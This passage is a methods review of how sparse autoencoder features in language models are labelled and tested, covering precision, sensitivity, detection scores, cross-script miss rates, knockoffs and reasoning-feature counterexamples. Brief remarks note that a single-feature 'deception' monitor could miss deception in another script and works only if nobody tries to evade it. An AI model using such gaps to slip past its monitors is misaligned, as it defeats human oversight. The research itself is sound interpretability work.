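Drawing new examples from the same corpus changed the scores far more than switching the labelling model did. For three of the four scores, the ten best features from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. This instability did not show in the averages over all features. For Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

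These coefficients need some caution because reliability would be low even with little noise if most features had labels of about equal quality, leaving few lasting differences to detect. Scores can also differ between corpora because a feature is specialised, as a feature for legal language should score differently on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between the Pile and C4, where specialisation is a less likely explanation because both consist of general web text.

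The study also reports that the labels stayed similar when the texts changed, but it measured similarity with embeddings and BERTScore, which can both miss important differences.

### Precision and sensitivity

A label can be wrong in two ways, which researchers can measure separately. Precision is the share of texts activating the feature that match its label, and sensitivity is the share of texts matching the label that activate the feature.

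precision = texts that fit and fire / all texts that fire

sensitivity = texts that fit and fire / all texts that fit

Suppose a feature has the label "earthquakes", and a corpus contains 100 passages about earthquakes. The feature fires on 30 of them and, more weakly, on 20 passages about other subjects, such as landslides.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| About earthquakes | 30 | 70 |
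| About something else | 20 | Many thousands |

The ten strongest activations are all on earthquake passages, so the label looks perfect. But over the whole corpus, its precision is 0.6 (30/50) and its sensitivity is 0.3 (30/100).

Looking at more activating examples would help with only one of these problems. If the researcher read all 50 passages on which the feature fires, she would find the ones about landslides. She would still miss the 70 earthquake passages on which it doesn't fire, because a list of activating texts excludes them. To find those, she would have to collect passages about earthquakes without using the feature.

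The feature may be dependable despite those 70 passages, and the label too broad. Perhaps the other 30 are all news reports that give an earthquake's magnitude, and the 70 are about building codes and geology. A label such as "news reports of an earthquake's magnitude" would then have a much higher sensitivity.

Precision and sensitivity both depend on the texts in the corpus as well as on the label and the feature. With ten times as many landslide passages, the feature would fire on 200 of them, and precision would fall to 30/230, or 0.13, with no change in the feature or the label. Sensitivity would rise if the corpus had more news and fewer geology textbooks.

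### Error rates of GPT-4's labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both numbers for the labels that Bills and colleagues had produced. GPT-4 had written and scored labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 labels at random from the highest-scoring 0.6%, so their results describe only the labels that GPT-4 had rated best.

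To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the label. Average sensitivity was 0.64 and average precision was 0.50. (The paper uses the terms the other way round, with precision for the first figure and recall for the second, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

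Even for the best labels, about a third of the phrases that matched the label did not fire the neuron, and half of the phrases that fired it did not match the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday. The labels did contain some information, because the F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error, was 0.56 for the correct pairs and 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons.

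GPT-4's scores didn't reveal these errors because the texts used for scoring rarely included cases where the label was wrong. To score a label, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations on five top examples and five random texts. Suppose a neuron is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001" but fires only on "2000". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of including a mention. The label would almost always get a perfect score, although its sensitivity is only 0.5 if both years are equally common in the test. Among the 300 neurons, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score didn't indicate a better label within this top group.

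The test is strict in counting any activation above zero, since a neuron's weakest activations may be noise. It also concerns neurons in a 2019 model. These error rates shouldn't be applied directly to features, but feature labels come from much the same procedure.

### Sensitivity without a label

When texts that fit a label don't activate the feature, the problem may be with the feature or the label. *DECODE* describes this as a general problem with automatic labelling, because there is no correct label to compare with and any of the autoencoder, the labelling model and the scoring method can fail.

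*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* measures how reliably a feature activates on similar texts, without using the feature's label. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten strongest, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. They defined sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated the feature. In early trials, adding a label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers thought this was because the labels were sometimes too general.

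The main test used an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. The top examples for these features suggested a clear meaning, but the features did not activate on most similar texts.

Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini does not seem to explain the failures. Human judges compared 62 of the texts that failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature.

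Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers excluded rare features and features that stopped firing when a passage was shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders and probably favoured simple features.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a cause for some of these failures in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They studied autoencoders that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each activation. If *k* is 3 and four features score 5.00, 4.00, 2.01 and 2.00, the first three are active. A paraphrase that raises the fourth feature's score to 2.02 will deactivate the third, even though the third feature's own score hasn't changed.

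Rare features are often close to this cutoff. In autoencoders for GPT-2, rare features stayed active on a paraphrase 64.5% of the time when *k* was 32, but only 49.7% when *k* was 128. Common features stayed active more than 95% of the time in the main comparison. The features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. A larger *k* also made the autoencoder reproduce the model's activations more accurately, so choosing an autoencoder for its accuracy could make its rare features less dependable. The researchers' modified training method raised the sensitivity of rare features by about 9 percentage points.

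These two studies give higher figures for most features than the study of GPT-4's labels gave for neurons, but their tests are easier. Their new texts imitate or paraphrase texts that already made the feature fire, usually in the same language and style. A feature could score 1 on such a test and still not fire on the same idea in another language.

### The same sentence in two scripts

Karne tested labels across languages with the 300 sentences described earlier. The Cyrillic and Latin versions of a Serbian sentence differ only in their letters, so a feature that responds to content should fire on both or on neither.

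The experiment used Gemma-3-27B and autoencoders with 16,384 features at four of its layers. Karne selected pairs of a feature and a sentence in two steps:

1. The feature had to fire on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of the sentence. These differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to something in the content.
2. The feature's label had to describe content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than a language or a kind of spelling. Claude Sonnet wrote the labels through Neuronpedia's pipeline, and another Claude model sorted them.

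For each pair, Karne then checked whether the feature also fired on four other versions of the same sentence. The miss rate is the percentage of pairs in which it did not.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
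| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to fire on the Cyrillic Serbian version of a sentence almost five times as often as on an English paraphrase. They failed about 35% more often in Cyrillic Serbian than in Latin-script Serbian, with a 95% interval of 23% to 48%. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Two smaller Gemma models showed a similar pattern, and so did labels from Google's Gemini. The Serbian texts in the table come from professional translations, so errors in the model-written Serbian paraphrases don't affect these figures.

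The miss rates are lower for languages and scripts with more text on the web. English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for under 0.3%, with more Serbian written in Latin letters than in Cyrillic. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms the model saw most often in training. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across four versions of a text, and nobody outside Google knows exactly what Gemma's training data contained.

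The features still respond to meaning. When Karne replaced a Cyrillic sentence with an unrelated one, the miss rate at layer 53 was 96.3%, so 34.6% is much closer to success than to chance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports even broader generalisation, with features from an autoencoder trained only on text also responding to images of the same concepts, though it calls this observation very preliminary. A label can therefore be too narrow as well as too broad.

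### What the miss rates measure

Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's top examples, so anyone who judged the labels by those examples, as is usual, would have accepted nearly all of them.

The labelled concept was clearly present in 25 of the 60 sentences, partly present in 10, and absent from 25. In the last 25 cases, the label gave no reason to expect the feature to fire in Serbian, or in English and Russian, where it did fire. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

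The misses include two kinds of error: failures of sensitivity, where the concept is present and the feature does not fire, and poor precision, where the feature responds to something the label leaves out. The miss rate of 34.6% is a good measure of how inconsistently features respond to the same content, but it isn't 1 minus the labels' sensitivity. Calculating sensitivity would require knowing how often the concept was present in the sentences that did not produce a miss, which the check did not cover. The check is also small, and its only judge was the author, who could see the layer and the script.

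Removing the second selection step supports this reading. When Karne included every feature that fired in English and Russian, whatever its label, the results were much the same. At layer 53, the miss rate for Serbian in Latin letters was 24.3% without the step and 25.6% with it. The failure is mainly in the features, and the labels are misleading because they don't indicate it.

The figures may also undercount how often features fired, because the study recorded them only at the last token of each sentence. If the "Olympic athletes" feature fired on the skier's name in the middle of the Cyrillic sentence but was inactive by the end, the study would have counted a miss.

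The selection also favoured English and Russian, because every feature had to fire on one version of the sentence in each of these languages, while Serbian wasn't used in the selection. If Karne had selected features with English and Serbian, the Russian miss rate would probably have been higher. The English paraphrase had a further advantage, because the Russian paraphrase used for selection was a translation of it. Karne therefore describes the gaps between Serbian and the other languages as upper bounds. The comparison between Serbian's two alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither was used in the selection, and it is the strongest result in the study.

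Finally, a related feature may have fired instead. If a general feature for sport was active on the Cyrillic sentence, the model may still have represented the skier. The misses are therefore poor evidence that Gemma understands Serbian less well. They matter more when a monitor relies on a single feature. A monitor that used a feature labelled "deception" could work in English and miss the same deception in Cyrillic, even if another feature fired.

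### Labels from broader evidence

Several remedies change the evidence given to the labelling model. The simplest is to include weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from top examples tend to be concise and specific but don't cover the other texts on which the feature fires. Labels written from a random sample of all the activating texts covered more of them, though they sometimes described the strongest activations less well. Taking examples from every tenth of the activation range could make the labels too broad to be useful. In the earthquake example, a model given the landslide texts might produce the label "natural disasters", which would raise precision but lower sensitivity further, because floods and hurricanes would count as matching texts.

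Sampling from several corpora and sampling from several languages would address different gaps. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using more than one dataset. Karne suggests choosing top examples in several languages or marking features that respond inconsistently to translations, but didn't test whether either change produces better labels.

Another approach is to show the labelling model near misses, which are texts that resemble the top examples but don't fire the feature. If the model is given only Dart code, "web development" is a reasonable label. Adding JavaScript tutorials that don't fire the feature would rule that label out. Random texts are much less useful, because "web development" distinguishes Dart code from a cake recipe just as well as "Dart" does. The imitations that failed to fire a feature in the sensitivity study would be a good source of near misses.

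Some features need more than one description. PRISM, a method that Kopf and colleagues published in 2025, writes several for each feature. For a unit like neuron 221, it would describe songs and historical dates separately instead of covering both with one vague phrase. But if all the examples came from Quora, PRISM would miss the dates, so it works best with a broad set of texts.

A label can also describe what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple theme. To score such a label, they generate text from the same prompt with and without the feature artificially increased, and ask how much more probable the label becomes:

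score = average over prompts of [log P(label, given the altered text) − log P(label, given the ordinary text)]

The researchers compare features only at equal intervention strengths, because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe whatever the feature normally does. Labels based on these interventions give causal evidence, which is useful for steering. They still depend on a prompt set, since the score is an average over the prompts the researchers chose for the model to continue.

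In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label features without using example texts. They add a feature's direction to a language model's activations and train the model to describe what was added. Once trained, the model can label new features from their directions alone. However, they trained it on Neuronpedia labels, which came from top examples, so it may have learned to reproduce those labels' faults. Its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of ordinary test features at layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B, and for 26.7% at layer 53. Where the two disagree, either could be wrong, so these percentages do not measure accuracy.

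## Tests that try to prove a feature label wrong

A feature label is a guess about how the feature behaves on text that the labelling model did not read. In the standard test, described in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, a second language model predicts the feature's activations on new text from the label alone.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose a feature has the label "musical instruments", and one of the new texts is "She sold her cello on Friday". Researchers commonly use three versions of the test:

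- **Simulation:** the model predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so only the pattern matters. Predicting 9 on "cello" and 0 elsewhere is perfect whether the true activation on "cello" is 2 or 20.
- **Detection:** the model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. If the mark is on "Friday", the right answer is no.

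Bills and colleagues scored their neuron labels by simulation. Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing as substitutes that cost at most a fifth as much. They checked all three methods against human ratings. The table shows these results alongside the reliabilities from van der Ben and colleagues, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Reliability with new examples | Reliability with a reworded label |
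|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.60 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Fuzzing scores agree best with human judgement, but they are the only scores that change a great deal when the label is reworded. These results are compatible because a score can match human judgement on one set of examples and still change on another, and because the studies used different models and features. For simulation, a feature's score on one sample of examples gives essentially no information about its score on another.

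This makes it risky to compare autoencoders by their label scores. In Pythia-160M, which examples were sampled accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%.

Even scores with the same name can be calculated differently. Van der Ben and colleagues report detection as an AUROC, while *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines it as accuracy, the share of held-out passages that the model classifies correctly. If a feature fired in a tenth of the passages, a model that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 0.9 but an AUROC of 0.5.

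### Easy negatives

In the detection test of van der Ben and colleagues, the model has to separate the passages that activate the feature most strongly from random ones. As with GPT-4's neuron labels, random texts rarely expose a label that is too broad. The earlier feature labeled "earthquakes", for example, fires only on news reports of an earthquake's magnitude. A model given this label will accept every passage about earthquakes and reject everything else, so it makes mistakes only on negatives that are about earthquakes but don't fire the feature, such as passages on building codes. These get the same score as the positives, so if they make up a share *h* of the negatives, the AUROC is 1 − *h*/2.

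| Share of negatives about earthquakes | Detection score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (random passages, say) | 0.9995 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The label is equally wrong in every row, but it looks perfect when tested against random negatives. Testing it against hard negatives reveals that it is useless for predicting which earthquake passages activate the feature.

Pythia-160M's average detection scores, all below 0.69, are well under the first row, so many labels do poorly even on the easy test.

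*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) takes its hard negatives from other features. For each feature, it finds the other features that fire on the most similar texts. It then pairs a text that the original feature fires on with a text that one of these neighbours fires on, and asks a model which fits the label better. The score is the share of pairs the model gets right. A label such as "plural nouns" would score poorly if the neighbours also respond to plural nouns.

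The paper's less demanding alternative is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. In one set of existing annotations, this would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101. The penalty seems too crude, because the label could be true of all 101 features. The paired test at least measures whether the label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours.

### Features that stand out by chance

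Researchers often start with a concept and search for features that respond to it. If they test an autoencoder's 16,384 features, none of which is related to the concept, and accept every one with a p-value below 0.01, they can expect about 164 false positives (16,384 × 0.01) and could publish the 20 strongest with a plausible explanation for each.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.0000006. This makes even one false find unlikely, but it can also discard many real ones. A less strict method is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false finds among all those reported. Suppose that 200 of the 16,384 features have a real connection with the concept and the original test detects 150 of them. It will also accept about 162 of the others, so 52% of the reported features are false. Controlling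 the rate at 10% still allows some false finds but keeps their expected share to at most 10%.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method for this, knockoffs, to autoencoder features. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the procedure that generates it never uses the labels the researcher wants to predict. The experiment had five steps:

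1. Run Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked as positive or negative, and record the activations of 32,768 features.
2. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation, because estimating the correlations reliably takes more sentences than features.
3. Generate a knockoff of each.
4. Train a single classifier on all 1,024 columns to predict whether a review is positive.
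5. For each feature, compute *W*, the size of the classifier's weight on the feature minus the size of its weight on the knockoff.

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its copy, and *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −*t* therefore estimates how many useless features are above *t*. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest *t* for which:

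(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have had a *W* of −0.158 or less, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 13/129, just over 0.1.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but doesn't limit how many real features it misses. 332 features had a positive *W*, which leaves at most 180 with a negative one. If useless features are split evenly between positive and negative, the surplus of positive values suggests that at least 150 or so features have a real connection to sentiment. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative *W* as misleading, although useless features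 are expected to produce negative values under this method.

The 10% guarantee depends on the copies being realistic. Enkhbayar generates them from a normal distribution, but autoencoder features are often exactly zero, and one of the ten best features found was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero, so the classifier might treat the original and the copy differently for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The true rate could therefore be above or below 10%.

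Even exact control would only protect against chance. A feature that responds to the word "boring" has a real connection with negative film reviews, but "negative sentiment" is still the wrong label for it. The test also examines only one trained autoencoder, and another training run may produce different features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked each one's features by how much removing them damaged the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. A researcher who studies the most important features could therefore be labelling features specific to one run, even if she controls for chance across texts.

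### A hundred candidates for a reasoning feature

Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on written-out reasoning with activations on other text. Written-out reasoning is full of stock phrases such as "wait" and "let me consider", so a feature found this way may be responding to the phrases rather than the reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to refute such labels. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keeps firing when the reasoning is reworded.

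They first recorded every feature's highest activation in each of 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, all up to 64 tokens long. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and kept the top 100 as candidates. Every candidate also had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test at 0.01, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

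The main experiments tested seven combinations of model and layer, each on two collections of reasoning texts, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both collections, so most of the supposed reasoning features depended on the choice of collection.

The second step was token injection. For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these, usually three tokens, into ordinary passages and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as at the start or scattered through the text, and classified each feature by its largest response.

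| Features | Strong response (*d* of 0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Weak (0.2–0.5) | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27, mathematics | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Average of all 14 main configurations | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B, general questions | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B, general questions | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

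The paper's abstract reports that 45% to 90% of the candidates responded across 22 configurations. That range covers only the 14 main configurations and includes weak responses. Strong responses alone range from 23% to 66%. When the other eight configurations are included, which use other models or other ways of ranking the features, the range for weak and strong responses together is 43% to 96%.

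If activations were normally distributed, an altered passage would score higher than an unaltered one about 56% of the time with a *d* of 0.2, and about 71% of the time with a *d* of 0.8. A feature at the weak end of this range responds somewhat to the tokens, but they can hardly explain all of its activity. Most of the responses in the two Gemma 2 models were this weak.

### Searching for counterexamples

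Features that didn't respond to injection went on to a third test. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the texts on which a feature was most active and proposed what it might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- A false positive is a text without reasoning that activates the feature. It counted if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts.
- A false negative is a paraphrase of a reasoning text that keeps the reasoning but silences the feature. It counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of the maximum.

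These correspond to failures of precision and sensitivity. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop after three successes of each kind. It then classified the feature using all the evidence.

The researchers tested 248 features from the main configurations this way, and none passed. Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. None of another 117 features from Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 models passed either.

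One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on a passage about how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. An explanation generated by Gemini was that the feature detects a first-person writing style with words like "first" and "next" and adverbs like "effectively". A text in this style about filtering a colony's water supply activated the feature strongly. A plain version of the sticker problem did not activate it, although it still contained the subtraction. "First-person accounts of a procedure" is therefore a better label for this feature than "reasoning".

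Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three highest-ranked features. They report minimal changes or a loss of accuracy, but some losses were large. One feature reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, from 37.9% to 13.6%, which is worse than guessing. The intervention added twice the feature's maximum activation and may simply have disrupted the model, so the result is weak evidence in either direction. Ma and colleagues don't treat steering as a reliable test of what a feature represents.

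### Why sparsity could favour a stock phrase

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect features like this. In their simplified model, every reasoning text contains the same cue, such as "wait", which adds an amount *a* to the activation along one direction. The content of the reasoning has a typical size of *b* and is spread at random over *k* − 1 other directions, in a different mixture for each text:

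activation = *a* × (cue direction) + *b* × (content)

The autoencoder has one feature for each of the *k* directions. It sets their values, *z*, to minimise:

squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of *z*)

The second term is the penalty that makes the autoencoder sparse, and λ sets its strength. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, each feature's value can be solved for separately. It is the activation's projection onto the feature's direction, moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the projection is smaller than λ/2.

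The cue therefore keeps a value of *a* − λ/2. The content is worse off, because each of its directions has a typical size of only *b*/√(*k* − 1), which can easily fall below λ/2. Measuring the retained content by the sum of its squared values, the theorem says that the expected amount is at most:

*b*² × √(2/π) × exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

For example, let *a* and *b* be 1 and λ be 0.5. The cue keeps a value of 0.75, or 56% of its squared size, regardless of *k*. The table gives the expected share for the content, using the exact expression from the proof. (The bound is looser, at 1.4% for 100 directions.)

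| Directions over which the content is spread | Share of the content retained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 25 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.24% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features. Their model, which they describe as idealised, leaves out how an autoencoder learns its features and assumes that the right ones are already available.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the cue stays constant while the content varies. It shows that sparsity favours stable components over varying ones, regardless of whether they represent words or meanings. If a model added the same "working through a problem" component to every reasoning text, the autoencoder would keep that component just as it keeps "wait". Researchers want to know whether such a component exists, but the theorem's assumptions rule it out from the start.

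### Could any feature have passed?

Noise probably does little to inflate the results, even though each feature is classified by its largest response to eight kinds of injection. With 500 passages on each side, the standard error of *d* is about 0.06, so a feature that did not respond to the injected tokens would rarely reach 0.2 by chance, even in the highest of eight results. Using the largest response does change the question from how a feature typically responds to whether any of the eight kinds of injection can activate it.

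The comparison with unaltered text is a bigger weakness, because inserting almost any odd words into a passage might raise a feature's highest activation. To show that the tokens that activate the feature most strongly are responsible, the researchers would also have to insert equally odd words unrelated to the feature.

Mean activations can also make the effect of injection look larger than it is. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, altered passages had a mean activation of 550, nearly the same as the 558 for reasoning texts, but their median was 69, compared with 144 for reasoning texts. A minority of very high activations accounts for the similar means.

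A response to injection doesn't always mean that the label is wrong, either. "Therefore" is evidence of reasoning, so a model that estimates whether a text contains reasoning should raise its estimate when the word appears. The second condition of the definition rules out a feature that uses this evidence, even if it also uses much better evidence. Benchmark layouts raised a similar problem, since a model can reasonably infer from them that it is being tested.

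In the counterexample search, each success is fairly convincing, because a false positive needs a higher activation than most reasoning texts are likely to produce. But three successes in up to 50 attempts is an easy standard to meet. If a feature responded correctly to 90% of the challenges of each kind, and the attempts were independent, 50 of each kind would still produce at least three false positives and three false negatives about 79% of the time. The actual searches were faster. Among 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, three-quarters needed no more than two, so failures must have been common in the texts that Gemini wrote.

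Those texts are not independent, since language models tend to repeat themselves. The three published false positives for the feature in the sticker example are closer to one counterexample than to three, because each opens with someone helping a colony or some developers "effectively" and "first comprehensively" doing a chore.

Some of the judgements are also debatable. One text that Gemini classed as containing no reasoning lists, in order, what the writer must clarify before describing a piece of software, which many readers would call planning. In the other direction, one original passage describes someone thinking about how to answer a question on AI research, but its paraphrase only reports recent trends. The deliberation is gone, so the feature may be correctly inactive on the paraphrase. Gemini both wrote these texts and classified the features, so a separate check by people would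 have been useful.

The study also lacks a positive control, a feature that should pass the test. Without one, the result of zero out of 248 could mean either that none of these features tracks reasoning or that no feature could pass. The candidates were weak detectors. In one configuration, the 100 features with the highest AUROCs averaged only 0.667, so a reasoning passage outscored an ordinary one about two times in three. Such features were unlikely to meet a definition that requires reliable firing on reasoning.

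How much a counterexample matters depends on the claim. "This feature represents reasoning" implies that the feature responds to reasoning in any wording, so a few clear failures are strong evidence against it. "This feature usually fires more on reasoning than on web text" is a statistical claim, which rare or artificial counterexamples don't refute. A monitor might be useful even if only the second claim is true, as long as nobody is trying to evade it.

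A failure rate would be informative for both claims. Researchers could have a model write 200 texts that use the stock phrases of reasoning but contain no reasoning, and 200 paraphrases of randomly chosen reasoning passages. The feature's activations would not guide the writing. If 20 of the first 200 activated the feature, its false positive rate on such texts would be 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 15%. Researchers could test other features and a simple word-based classifier on the same texts to see whether 10% is good or bad. Readers would then know how often the label fails, and not only that it can, though the rate would still depend on how the texts were written.

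Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features selected by contrast. They don't rule out features that respond partly to stock phrases and partly to reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features or encoded nonlinearly. They also don't argue against using sparse autoencoders. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis, and trying injections and paraphrases before naming the feature after a behaviour.

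## Controls, held-out prompts and the claims a small set can support

Twenty prompts can be plenty for one claim and nearly useless for another. Most interpretability claims are one of four kinds, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens on this prompt | The model works out "Texas" before it answers "Austin" | An intervention on that prompt |
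| A component has an effect over these prompts | Replacing one attention head's output lowers the logit difference on these 200 prompts | An intervention on every prompt, with the spread of the effects |
| A mechanism serves a task in general | This circuit performs indirect object identification | Interventions on prompts from a named population, including kinds the researcher did not use to find the mechanism |
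| One model has more of a property than another | Larger models are more aware of being tested | The same varied wordings for every model, and enough models |

### Causal strength and the range of prompts

Joshi and colleagues rank claims by the causal evidence they need, using a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their refusal example has already shown the first two levels, association (activations predict refusal) and intervention (changing the activations changes how often the model refuses). The third level, the counterfactual, concerns whether different activations would have made the model refuse one particular prompt to which it gave a harmful answer.

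Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. An intervention can show that replacing a component's output is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on that component, because the model may be able to produce the same answer another way. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse both putting the component's normal activation into a run without the behaviour, to see whether the behaviour returns, and putting an abnormal activation into a normal run, to see whether it disappears.

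They also argue that ordinary patching cannot establish counterfactuals, which require a model of what else stays fixed. This seems too strict for claims about activations. A researcher can rerun a language model with the same weights on the same prompt, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Suppose she runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" but replaces the layer 5 activations with those from "The Colosseum is in", and the answer changes from Paris to Rome. She then knows that this replacement changes this answer. It is harder to conclude that layer 5 encodes location, because the two sets of activations may differ in other ways.

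The hierarchy ranks causal evidence by type, regardless of how many prompts were tested. An intervention on one template therefore ranks above a classifier that works on 41 datasets, because the classifier shows only an association. Joshi and colleagues treat transfer to new conditions as a separate question, which they call transportability. Comparisons between models also depend on whether rewording the prompts would change how the models rank.

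### What one prompt can establish

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied single prompts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital.

To find out, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how features affect one another and the answer on one prompt. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The graph comes from a replacement model, which approximates parts of the original model using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one.

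Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step affects the answer on this prompt, and testing many more prompts would add little support for that claim.

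One prompt can also refute a universal claim. In one rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the final word, "rabbit", at the line break before the second line began. Changing the features at that point changed how the line ended. This one case refutes the claim that language models never plan ahead because they write one token at a time. Similarly, a single DoubleIO prompt shows that "output the name that isn't repeated" can't be the whole algorithm for indirect object identification.

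The evidence is much weaker for the more general claim that Claude plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned its rhymes in the other poems, or the replacement model may have lacked the relevant features.

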